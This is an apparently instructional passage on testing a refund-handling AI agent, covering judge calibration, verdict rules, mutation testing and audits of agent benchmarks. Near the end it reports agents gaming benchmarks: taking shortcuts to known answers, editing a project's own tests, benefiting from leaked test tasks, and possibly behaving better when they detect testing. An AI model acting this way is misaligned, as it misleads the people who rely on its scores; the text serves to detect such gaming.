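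A correction formula also cannot recover the true defect rate if the test reports no failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic test passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The judge caused only part of the problem. In a set of 220 conversations, it had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never used the judge's scores.

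A team can misjudge which of two agent versions is better if it uses the same Se and Sp for both. Suppose the refund agent's old version has a true pass rate of 0.80 and a judged pass rate of 0.80. The new version writes longer and friendlier replies, and the judge now passes half of the bad ones, so Sp falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If the new version's true pass rate is 0.70, its judged pass rate is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.815. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 0.82. The new version is 10 points worse but appears 2 points better after correction, and the correction has made the error slightly larger.

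*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. The paper compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was better by 0.048. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected difference was −0.127, and the correction with shared error rates changed it to −0.330, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its Youden's J (Se + Sp − 1) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Because the correction divides by J, a low value greatly magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

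Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from −0.64 to 0.53. Another method did better. It starts from the pass rate that people found on a labelled sample of the version's own outputs, then adjusts it with the judge's verdicts on all the outputs:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

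The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this type of estimator is also more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula. On the biology questions, the estimator got the direction right, but its estimate of 0.149 was about three times too large.

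Fiedler recommends labelling outputs from both versions and reporting J for each, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. A clear difference is a reason not to share error rates, but sharing can be unsafe even without one. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and their values of J did not differ significantly, but correcting with shared error rates still produced an apparently clear difference of −0.089 between the models.

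### Calibrating the judge on human labels

To get usable values of Se and Sp, the shop has to calibrate its judge, which means comparing it with people and adjusting it. A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. Someone who knows the refund policy labels a varied set of replies, one item of the list at a time.
2. The team divides the labelled replies into a development set and a held-out set.
3. The team improves the judge's instructions and examples using only the development set.
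4. It runs the finished judge on the held-out set and calculates Se and Sp for each item.

The held-out set matters because a team that adjusts the judge's instructions until it grades 50 replies correctly has partly fitted the instructions to those 50. The labeller should not see the judge's verdicts. In the study of recommendations, the labelling form showed them, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls the labels towards the judge's answer.

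The set also needs enough bad replies. If 95% of replies are good, a random sample of 100 contains about five bad ones, far too few to estimate specificity. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid even if the share of bad outputs differs between the labelled set and the test runs, provided Se and Sp stay the same. The shop can therefore add bad replies from older versions of its agent, as long as they are about as hard to recognise as the current version's mistakes. Adding only failures that the judge has already caught would make specificity look too high.

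Labelled examples from the development set can also go into the judge's prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this in *Autorubric* on students' chemistry answers, with a balanced mix of verdicts so that the judge would not learn to expect mostly passes. Five examples raised accuracy on 819 held-out decisions from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. On a set of chatbot conversations, examples helped two judges slightly and made a third, weaker one worse. No setting they tested helped every judge, so a team has to measure the effect on its own judge.

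*Autorubric* also makes a separate call to the judge for each criterion, so that one verdict doesn't influence the next. For example, a judge that has rated an agent's polite refusal highly may be more likely to accept its explanation. Han and Kim cite earlier work in which separate calls tended to improve agreement with people. Separate calls also let the shop change one criterion without recalibrating the others.

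If the judge may answer "unknown", the team needs to decide how to count that answer before measuring Se and Sp. Skipping the criterion when the judge answers "unknown" makes the judge look more accurate if it mainly gives that answer on hard replies, so the team should report how often this happens. The team also has to use the same rule in calibration and testing, or the measured error rates won't apply to the test results.

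### People change their criteria while grading

Calibration treats the human labels as correct, but people often change their minds about what counts as correct. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this among users of EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build assertions. A language model suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each, as code or as instructions for a judge, while the user marks outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then selects the checks that best match those marks, using a method adapted from SPADE.

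Nine practitioners who used language models in their work tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also showed them what their criteria should be. Some graded outputs before writing any criteria, but they still refined their criteria as they graded more and went back to change earlier grades. The researchers call this "criteria drift". Nine people are too few to show how common it is, but the study gives good reason to doubt that a team can finalize its criteria before reading any outputs.

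The same could easily happen with the refund list. The shop's expert might accept "you're outside the refund window" as a statement of the 30-day limit, then read a reply that gives the limit as 14 days and decide that replies must state the number of days. The expert would then reject replies like the first one, so the earlier and later labels would follow different rules, and a judge that applied either rule perfectly would seem to make mistakes.

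It is therefore best to let the criteria change while the expert grades the development set, and to label the held-out set only once the criteria have settled. If the held-out replies still change the expert's mind about a criterion, the team has to revise it and relabel every reply for it. If the team also adjusts the judge's instructions in response to those replies, it needs new held-out replies to measure Se and Sp, because the old ones have been used for development.

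## Combining code checks and judged concepts into one verdict

Each run of the refund case gives the shop several results from code and one from the judge for every concept and forbidden claim. To estimate a pass rate, the shop has to combine these into one verdict per run. Anthropic lists three options: every assertion must pass, a weighted score must reach a threshold, or a hybrid of the two. In one common hybrid, some assertions are gates, and failing any of them fails the run. The others count towards a coverage score, which must reach its own threshold.

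### One bad run under three rules

Suppose the case has five assertions:

- No refund exists for the order (code).
- Store credit for the order totals at most 80 euros (code).
- The agent says that it can't refund the order (judge).
- The agent says that the 30-day limit has passed (judge).
- The agent never says that a refund has been or will be issued (judge).

In one bad run, the agent politely refuses, explains the limit, promises nothing, and issues the refund anyway. This run violates only the first assertion. The weighted average is calculated like weighted coverage, but over all five assertions. With equal weights the bad run scores 4/5, so it passes at a threshold of 0.8. The table compares this rule with the other two. In the hybrid, the refusal and the 30-day limit are concepts, and the agent must express at least half of them. The other three assertions are gates. The last column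 assumes that the code checks make no mistakes and that the judge wrongly rejects each of its three assertions 5% of the time, independently.

| Rule | Agent says the right things but issues the refund | Agent refuses without giving the reason | Share of perfect runs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must pass | Fails | Fails | 14% |
| Weighted average of at least 0.8 | Passes | Passes | 0.7% |
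| Gates, plus half of the concepts | Fails | Passes | 5% |

The weighted average rarely fails a perfect run, but it gives an improper refund and a missing explanation the same score. Cao and colleagues criticise existing evaluation methods for treating all measures as "compensable", meaning that a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. They prevent this by requiring a run to pass all six of their checks, but acknowledge that this treats a minor violation like a serious one. The shop can avoid that problem by using gates only for violations it would never accept, such as an improper refund.

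A large weight can also act as a gate. Failing an assertion is enough to fail the run if the assertion's share of the total weight is greater than 1 minus the threshold. If the refund assertion has a weight of 2 and the other four have 1 each, its share is 2/6, which exceeds 0.2, so the bad run scores 4/6 and fails. But if someone later adds five more assertions with a weight of 1, the same run scores 9/11 = 0.82 and passes. An explicit gate is safer because its effect doesn't depend on how many other assertions there are.

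Tuning the criteria's weights is probably not worth much effort. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and compared several ways of weighting and grouping them. None was consistently better, and one weighting scheme gained only 0.27 percentage points with one of the judges. All the methods were averages, so this isn't evidence against gates.

Teams can also switch from one rule to another by accident. According to *Assertions & metrics*, part of the documentation for the testing tool Promptfoo, every assertion with a nonzero weight must pass by default. If the team sets a threshold for the whole test, the weighted score determines the result instead, so the test can pass even when individual assertions fail. A threshold of 0.8 would let the bad run through. To combine gates with a coverage threshold, the team can group the concepts into a set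 with its own threshold and leave the test as a whole without one.

A coverage threshold is stricter for some lists than for others. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tool use, checks each answer against a list of 1 to 23 claims and passes it if coverage is at least 0.75. Without the half credit given for partly fulfilled claims, an answer can miss two claims out of eight or one out of four and still pass, but none out of three. The threshold also doesn't control which claims are missing, so it suits lists whose items are about equally important. The refund list has two concepts, both required, so its threshold should be 1.

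### Caps and partial credit

A score of zero after a failed gate hides everything else the agent did. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, therefore uses a softer rule alongside gates. A run that fails a gate, for example by editing the project's own tests, scores 0. A run that fails a "blocker" keeps its weighted score up to a cap such as 0.60. If the refund assertion were a blocker with that cap, the bad run's score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The run would fail, as it does with a gate, but its score would still reflect what else the agent did correctly.

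Across 3,495 runs, blockers lowered 274 scores and gates set 80 to zero. Without either rule, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher, but the ranking of the seven models would have been the same. Gates may therefore matter little for ranking models but still be essential for deciding whether to accept a particular run. In *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for personal assistants, 11.2% of the runs that met every correctness criterion broke a safety criterion.

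Partial credit is useful for comparing systems that rarely succeed. The four weakest models in ExpertCrowd-SWE earned full credit in 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so a strict verdict would hardly have distinguished them. Their average scores ranged from 32% to 40%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. The shop should use the strict verdict to decide whether to release its agent, and the average score to see whether a failing agent is improving.

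### The cost of strictness

If a run must pass three judged assertions and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, a perfect run passes all three with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86, so about 14% of perfect runs fail. This assumes the judge's errors are independent. They may not be, since an unusually worded reply may cause errors on several assertions at once, but the share of perfect runs that fail stays between 5% and 15% however much the errors overlap.

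Strict rules can also make a fairly minor omission decide most verdicts. One ShellBench task asks the agent to choose a restaurant from conflicting records and name the files that support the choice. Of 846 runs, 828 chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed all nine criteria, and 518 failed only because they didn't name the required files. If naming the files had been optional, 87% of the runs would have passed instead of 26%. These were real failures because the user asked for the files, but a reader who saw only the pass rate might conclude that agents usually choose the wrong restaurant.

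The simplest remedy is to let fewer judged assertions affect the verdict. Hebbia builds agents for financial work, and its *Evaluating AI Agents* separates required criteria from additional ones, which measure advanced abilities and can't fail a run. In the refund case, the offer of store credit can be an additional criterion, because a different case tests what the agent may offer. In Promptfoo, giving an assertion a weight of 0 removes it from the verdict but keeps its measured value in the report.

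For the remaining assertions, the team can ask for a second judgment whenever the judge rejects one, because rejections may be wrong more often than acceptances. When people checked a sample of the ShellBench judge's decisions, they overturned 16 of 80 failures (20%) and 12 of 198 passes (6%).

However, a second judgment gives bad runs another chance to pass. Suppose two judges each accept 95% of good outputs and reject 80% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. Adding the second judge lowers the chance of wrongly rejecting a good output from 5% to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, but raises the chance of accepting a bad one from 20% to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 36%.

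Exam researchers have found the same trade-off. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, modelled the results of 147 medical students who had to pass three separate exams. Requiring all three wrongly failed 3.5% of qualified students, compared with at most 2% for any single exam. Allowing two retakes of each exam cut this to 0.2% but raised the share of unqualified students who passed from 17% to 53%. The model assumed that students learned nothing between attempts, which is unrealistic for exams but fits a transcript that is judged again, because the transcript does not change.

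The shop should therefore let a second judgment overturn a fail only where a false pass does little harm, as with a missing explanation for either of the two required concepts. For the forbidden promise, it can pass the run only if both judges find no promise. With the same error rates, this lowers the chance of missing a promise from 20% to 4%, but raises the chance of wrongly rejecting a good run from 5% to almost 10%.

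The second judge should be a different model or, better, a person, because the same model often repeats its error. When Rao and Callison-Burch combined three or five verdicts from the same judge, accuracy rose by at most 1.1 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and fell by 2.0 to 4.1 points for GPT-5.4 nano. Different models also share many errors, so the real reduction in false failures will be smaller than calculated.

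### When an assertion could not be evaluated

If the test's database query finds a refund, the agent has failed, but if the query can't reach the database, the team has learned nothing about the agent. Akka's *Concepts and vocabulary* distinguishes four outcomes of an evaluation: the evaluator returns pass or fail, abstains after processing the answer, has nothing to evaluate, or breaks.

Treating a missing answer from the judge as "no" is especially risky for forbidden claims. For example, a test can check that the agent didn't promise a refund by reversing the judge's answer to "Did the agent promise a refund?" If the judge times out and the missing answer is treated as "no", the test passes. Promptfoo avoids this for several kinds of judged assertion by counting a grader error as a failure even when the assertion is negated, but the failure count then includes faults in the test software.

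It is better to have a third verdict, "unresolved". A run fails if any gate or required concept fails, even if the software could not evaluate something else. If none of these has failed but a result that affects the verdict is missing, the run is unresolved. Koc and colleagues use a similar rule for criteria that their judge finds ambiguous, and count unresolved runs as not passing. *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch's grading software, can skip a criterion that the judge can't assess. Skipping is unsafe for a gate, because the run could pass without evidence that it met the gate's condition.

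The remedy depends on what went wrong:

| What happened | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The judge timed out or returned an unreadable answer | Calls the judge again on the same transcript |
| The judge answered "unknown" | Has a person read the transcript |
| The order was missing from the database at the start | Discards the run and repeats it |
| The agent looped until it reached the turn limit | Counts the run as a failure |

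The last row is easy to get wrong. Vrdoljak and colleagues sensibly excluded and repeated runs that failed for infrastructure reasons, but they did the same with 84 runs that reached the limit on steps or output, 55 of them from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A support agent that runs out of turns leaves the customer without an answer, so excluding such runs would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

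The team should report how many runs remain unresolved. If 90 runs pass, 6 fail and 4 are unresolved, the pass rate for all 100 runs is between 90% and 94%. Leaving out the four unresolved runs gives 93.75%, which is a fair estimate only if the reasons they were unresolved had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. The estimate may be unfair if, for example, the judge times out mostly on long conversations, in which the customer insisted the most.

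### The order of evaluation

Code checks should run first because they take little compute and quickly reveal a broken run. After the run, the software checks the end state and the tool calls, then runs the judge once for each item.

Once a gate has failed, the software could skip the judge, since the verdict can no longer change. But the judge's results help the team see what kind of failure occurred:

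| Refund in the database | Agent promises a refund | Agent says it can't refund | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent openly gave in |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent's actions contradicted its words |
| No | Yes | No | The agent promised money but never sent it |
| No | No | No | The agent avoided the question |

It is therefore worth recording every result, or at least calling the judge on a sample of the runs that failed a gate. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework that combines code checks and judged criteria into one weighted score, also stores each criterion's result and weight, and where the judges disagreed. Koc and colleagues could identify the problem with source naming only because they had a separate result for each criterion.

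### The complete refund case

The shop's case can now be written out in full:

```yaml
case: late_refund_customer_insists
capability: Does the customer's insistence change the agent's answer?
named_failure: >
  Issues a refund on a 45-day-old order when the customer
  insists after a refusal
starting_state:
  order: 80 euros, bought 45 days before the run
  refunds_and_credits: none
  conversation: >
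    The agent has looked up the order and refused once,
    without giving a reason
input:
  - "Why not? I want my money back."
  - "That isn't good enough. Please refund me."
  - "Refund me now or I'll leave a bad review."
gates:              # code; any failure fails the run
  - The refunds table has no row for this order
  - The agent never calls the refund tool for this order
  - Store credit for this order totals at most 80 euros
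concepts:           # judge; both required
  - The agent says that it can't refund this order
  - The agent says that the 30-day limit has passed
forbidden_claims:   # judge; any match fails the run
  - The agent says that a refund has been or will be issued
optional:           # recorded, but no effect on the verdict
  - The agent offers store credit
  - The agent stays polite
  - Number of turns and cost
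```

If the shop gets a second judgment on rejected concepts but not on the forbidden claim, the share of perfect runs that fail will drop from 14% to about 5.5%, assuming the judges' errors are independent.

The judge must grade only the messages that the agent writes after the prepared start. It may use the opening refusal as context, but the test's author wrote that refusal, so grading it would satisfy the first concept in every run. The refusal also leaves out the reason, and the customer begins by asking for it. If the refusal had already mentioned the 30-day limit, an agent could reasonably reply "as I said, I can't refund this" and fail the second concept for not repeating the limit.

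## Checking that a case catches the failure it names

The refund case now has an input, a starting state and a rule for its verdict. It also needs tests of its own, as any case does, because a mistake in any of these parts could make its results worthless. Suppose the shop moves its refunds to a new table and the test still queries the old one. The query will find no refund even when the agent has just issued one, and the team will take a long series of passes as evidence that the agent resists pressure.

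### Runs with a known verdict

The test that takes the least work is to grade runs whose correct verdict the author already knows. The author writes these runs by hand, with their messages, tool calls and end state, and gives them to the code checks and the judge as if the agent had produced them. In this table, the "good reply" is "I can't refund this order because the 30-day limit has passed, but I can offer you store credit."

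| Hand-written run | Correct verdict | Assertions that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives the good reply | Pass | None |
| The agent writes "Refunds end after 30 days and you've had this for 45, so the money can't go back to your card" | Pass | None |
| The agent issues a refund, then gives the good reply | Fail | Both refund gates |
| The agent issues a refund, cancels it so that no row remains, then gives the good reply | Fail | The gate on the refund tool |
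| The agent promises a refund, withdraws the promise, then gives the good reply | Fail | The forbidden claim |
| The agent says nothing | Fail | Both concepts |

The author should check the result of every assertion, because a run can get the correct verdict even when one assertion is broken. If the agent issues a refund and the query looks in the wrong table, the gate on the refund tool still fails the run. For the same reason, each bad run should differ from a good one in only one way. A crude bad run such as "Fine, here's your money" would fail for not mentioning the 30-day limit, whatever the query returned.

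Someone other than the author should write the reworded good replies or take them from real conversations, because the author tends to reuse the wording of the concept list. The judge should grade each run several times, since a single verdict may be a fluke. A few runs reveal only large errors, and measuring the judge's error rates requires the larger labelled set used for calibration.

A hand-written transcript shows that the checks accept a good run, but not that an agent can produce one. To show that, the team needs a script that carries out the good run in the test environment with the real tools. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends such an automatic solver. In the paired case with a 20-day-old order, the script would look up the order, issue the refund and confirm it to the customer. If the refund tool in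 the test environment rejects every request, the script will fail, showing that no agent could pass. Anthropic also recommends a reference solution for each task, and warns that when a frontier model never succeeds in 100 attempts, the task is usually broken.

### Systems that always give the same answer

A suite also needs to fail systems that ignore the input. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In some of the tasks, the customer requests something the airline forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct end state is then an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing can pass.

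A silent agent fails the refund case because the reply must express two concepts. An agent that always refuses and cites the 30-day limit would pass, so the suite also includes the 20-day case. If six of the shop's ten refund cases call for this refusal, the always-refusing agent scores 60%, and a real agent that scores 70% does little better. The team should run a few such simple agents (silent, always refusing, always refunding) and report their scores beside the real agent's.

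### Three checks for an assertion

Microsoft recommends three checks before a team applies an assertion to many outputs. Each assertion in the last column fails one of them.

| Check | The assertion passes if | An assertion that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Two reviewers reach the same result on the same output | "The agent explains the refusal properly", since reviewers may disagree about "it's against our policy" |
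| Discriminating | It separates good output from weak output | "The agent mentions the refund policy", since "our policy is flexible, so I've refunded you" also passes |
| Transferable | It holds on outputs that the author did not use to write it | "The agent says the order is outside our 30-day window", if the judge insists on the exact phrase from a sample reply |

The hand-written good and bad runs test whether an assertion is discriminating, and the reworded replies test whether it is transferable. Checking consistency takes a second person, because the author already knows what the assertion is supposed to mean. Microsoft advises fixing an assertion that fails any check before using it more widely, because testing it on more outputs will not make it more reliable.

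An assertion can be consistent and still useless. Any two reviewers will agree that a reply is in English, but that assertion would pass whether the reply refused a refund or granted one.

### Planting faults in the agent

Hand-written runs test the assertions, but not whether the customer's messages provoke the failure. If the customer accepted the first refusal, an agent that gives in to pressure would never be pressured, and it would pass every time. To test the whole case, the team has to run it on an agent they have deliberately made worse.

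Programmers call this mutation testing. They make slightly faulty copies of a program, called mutants, run the tests on each one and count how many the tests detect. Bhardwaj adapts the method to agents by changing one component: the prompt, the tools, the model or the context. For example, a mutant may lack one instruction, have a misleading tool description, use an older model or receive a truncated conversation.

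The shop can apply the method in five steps:

1. Run the case on the unchanged agent, for example 20 times.
2. Plant one fault.
3. Write down which cases and which assertions should now fail more often.
4. Run the case 20 times on the faulty agent, from the same starting state.
5. Compare the results for the whole case and for each assertion.

The prediction in step 3 matters because a fault can lower the pass rate for an unrelated reason. For example, if you plant a fault by removing the 30-day rule from the prompt, the agent won't know the limit and can't give it as the reason for refusing. The case will then fail on that concept even if the agent never issues a refund, so the lower pass rate would be no evidence that the refund gates work. A better fault for this case is an added instruction to issue a refund once a customer has complained three times, because it produces the named failure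 directly.

Breaking the order look-up should not affect the refund case, because the agent has already looked up the order in the prepared start, but it should lower the pass rate of the separate case that tests whether the agent finds out how old the order is. If both pass rates fall, the refund case probably depends on something its author did not intend.

Swapping in a weaker model is easy, but the result is hard to interpret. If the pass rate drops, the case can distinguish the two models, but they differ in so many ways that only the transcripts can show why. If it doesn't drop, the weaker model may be good enough to follow the rule.

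When a planted fault has no effect on the pass rate, the team should read the transcripts. If the faulty agent issued refunds and the case still passed, an assertion is broken. If the agent kept refusing, the customer may not be insistent enough, or the fault may not have changed the agent's behaviour. For example, the agent may have used a tool to fetch the 30-day rule after the team deleted it from the prompt.

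A mutant that behaves exactly like the original is called equivalent. No test can detect it, so Bhardwaj leaves it out of the mutation score:

mutation score = mutants detected / mutants that are not equivalent

No general method can identify equivalent mutants, so he presumes that a mutant is equivalent if a set number of runs shows no significant difference. He acknowledges that this may inflate the score, because faults too subtle for the tests to detect can be excluded from the calculation.

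The score also depends on how robust the agent is. Some of Bhardwaj's changes are nearly harmless, such as replacing "summarize" with "condense" or reordering the instructions. A good agent should behave the same after these changes, and a good test should still pass it. The shop should therefore count these changes separately from harmful faults, which should lower the pass rate.

### When a planted fault counts as detected

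In ordinary software, a test detects a mutant if it passes on the original and fails on the mutant. An unchanged agent can pass one run and fail the next, so for agents, detection has to be defined in terms of pass rates.

Suppose the unchanged agent passes 19 of 20 runs and the faulty one passes 16. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions, gives about a 17% probability of a drop at least this large if the fault had no effect, so the result is only weak evidence that the case detected the fault. If the faulty agent passes only 9 of 20, the probability is below 0.1%, and the team can be confident that the case detected it.

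Under Bhardwaj's definition, a suite detects ("kills") a mutant if at least one of these conditions holds for at least one case:

- The case's verdict changes. The verdict is "pass" if the whole confidence interval for the pass rate is at or above a chosen threshold, "fail" if it is entirely below, and "inconclusive" otherwise.
- The pass rates differ by at least a chosen minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
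- The distribution of the outputs, or of features such as the number of steps, differs significantly.

The middle condition is the most useful for checking a case. A verdict can change by chance if the pass rate is near the threshold. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, 180 passes in 200 runs count as a pass at a threshold of 0.85. By the same formula, 179 passes would be inconclusive, so a mutant that passed one run fewer would count as detected. A shift in the outputs is too easy to produce, because a mutant that only wrote longer replies would meet that condition even if it passed every assertion.

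Testing many cases also raises the chance of a false detection. With ten cases and a 5% significance level, a harmless change has up to a 40% chance of producing at least one significant difference if the tests are independent. The team can avoid much of this risk by looking only at the cases where it predicted an effect.

Bhardwaj's experiments don't yet show how well the method works. They cover 7,605 runs with five models in three settings: online shopping, customer support and programming. One group of runs was for mutation analysis, but the report doesn't give mutation scores or the number of mutants detected. In the experiment that compared testing methods, every pass rate stayed at 100%, so there was no drop for a pass/fail test to detect. Experiments with deliberately planted regressions were still in preparation. His theorem linking a high mutation score to the detection of real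 faults assumes that tests which catch simple faults also tend to catch complex ones. Good evidence supports this assumption for source code, but nobody has tested it at scale for changes to prompts and tools.

The main practical obstacle is the number of runs. Testing ten cases against ten faults, with 20 runs of each combination, takes 2,000 runs. Bhardwaj calculates that using only 30% of the fault types, and halving the runs of each combination by stopping once the result is clear, would cut the total by 85%. A small team could start with one fault per case, chosen to produce the failure that the case names.

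### What audits of published tests found

Audits keep finding serious defects in published benchmarks, although these often go through several rounds of expert review. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two properties that a sound test needs. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means the test reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The airline task lacks task validity, since the silent agent succeeds without knowing any ticketing rules. A test that queries the wrong table for a refund would lack outcome validity.

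They turned these properties into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, applied it by hand to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the problems they found. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing a single job. KernelBench, which tests low-level code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its tests didn't try enough kinds of input. The researchers chose benchmarks for their popularity and range of abilities, so seven in ten is not an estimate of how common these flaws are in benchmarks generally.

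Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit tasks on a much larger scale. The model examined the instructions, environment and grading of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major defects in 25.7% of the tasks. People reviewed 56 of these reports and confirmed 73% fully, or 91% including partial matches. The auditor also misses defects. On one benchmark of command-line tasks, a version that could read recorded runs fully identified 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had found independently. The true share of defective tasks could therefore be lower or higher than 25.7%.

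The rate varied from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety. Most of the major defects in mathematics were in the instructions, while about half of those in safety were in the grading. Safety grading often uses judges and lists of criteria. Tests of a support agent use them too, so their grading deserves particular attention.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five models to look for contradictions among each task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment. Across 102 scientific data-analysis tasks, they found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one task, the instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution read. In another, the instruction specified chemical structures in a standard notation, but the grading script checked for the drug's name.

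The researchers also tested the method on 50 biology tasks in which experts had independently corrected 24 problems. The five models together identified 20 of the 24, and the best single model identified 13. The models also flagged a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, which the experts had not flagged. The audit cost less than 15 dollars, or about 30 cents per task, but it produced 383 findings, including duplicates, so a person still has to sort them. The shop could use the same method by giving a model the refund case, the agent's prompt and the code for the checks, and asking it to find contradictions between them.

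Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined recorded runs instead of task files in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. They took 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, in which agents browsed websites or operated desktop software. Two models independently labelled every run, and two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of the others. The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 runs, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of those runs, the agent had succeeded but the check rejected its result. In the other 7, the task was broken, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

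The error rate depended on the benchmark. WebArena, which often matches answers as text, wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs, while the researchers found no wrong verdicts among 24 from WorkArena, which checks records in a business system. These samples are small, but they are consistent with end-state checks generally working better than text matching. The study included only runs recorded as failures, so it does not show how often the benchmarks pass bad runs.

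### Four kinds of defect

Most of these problems fall into four groups, which cause different errors and need different tests.

| Defect | Error it causes | In the refund case | A test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden requirement | False failure | A gate requires the agent to close the ticket, but nothing tells it to | A person attempts the task with only the information the agent gets |
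| Over-narrow check | False failure | The reply must contain the words "store credit" | Differently worded correct answers |
| Over-loose check | False pass | The only assertion is that no refund exists | Hand-written bad runs, a silent agent and planted faults |
| Shortcut | False pass | The prompt contains this very conversation as an example | The same case without the shortcut |

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, found a hidden requirement in its own benchmark. According to Anthropic, several tasks asked agents to reach a stated score, but the grading required a higher one. Models such as Claude lost credit for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. A reference run that reached exactly the stated score would have revealed the error. The shop should likewise test an order exactly 30 days old, after deciding whether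 its policy allows a refund on that day. A task that nobody can complete, like reading the missing battery, is an extreme case of a hidden requirement.

A check is often too narrow because its author did not foresee a good solution. On a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the test's author had planned, but the run failed the test. Anthropic considered the agent's solution better, and the check is wrong if the airline is happy to honour the loophole. However, an airline might prefer to close the loophole, in which case it should correct the policy and keep the check.

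Checks that are too loose can change a ranking as well as a score. SWE-bench Verified tests agents on real software bugs and accepts a fix if it passes human-reviewed tests. Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that some incorrect fixes also pass, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

A system that takes a shortcut may still produce a correct final result, so a stricter check of that result won't catch the shortcut. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents on the same benchmarks, removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* page in December 2025 because the agent's file of examples contained tasks from the test. KernelBench left the correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where a program could read them.

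Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, require evidence of three things before they call a score misleading: a shortcut was available, the run used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a file of answers and then ignores it has not inflated its score. They measure the effect as

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

on the same task. In one task, the agent had to design an efficient sorting procedure, but the best-known design was public. The agent submitted the published design, with no sign of any search of its own, and received full credit. Among 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, the researchers found such problems in 67% of the runs on one science benchmark. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They couldn't make this comparison for every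 run, so these figures are not an average effect.

The most likely shortcut with the refund agent is to copy a failing test conversation into the prompt as an example of what to do. The agent then passes the case but may still give in when a customer phrases the threat differently. Hiding some of the rewordings from whoever edits the prompt would reveal this. A system that detects it is being tested may also behave better than it would with real customers, and none of these checks would show the difference.

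### How a score rose from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025, its maintainers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who had tried the benchmark, then told them that a different set-up scored much higher and that some of the grading was wrong. The score later rose to 95%. Anthropic's summary attributes the rise to the new set-up and the corrected grading together, while the maintainers' account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, separates their effects.

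| Change | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Claude Code replaces the maintainers' own agent software | 78% |
| The maintainers regrade eight tasks by hand and remove one | 95% |

About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools. But Opus 4.1, an older model, did worse with the new scaffold, scoring 42% with Claude Code compared with 51% with the maintainers' software. So a low pass rate may reflect a poor match between model and scaffold, even when the test is sound.

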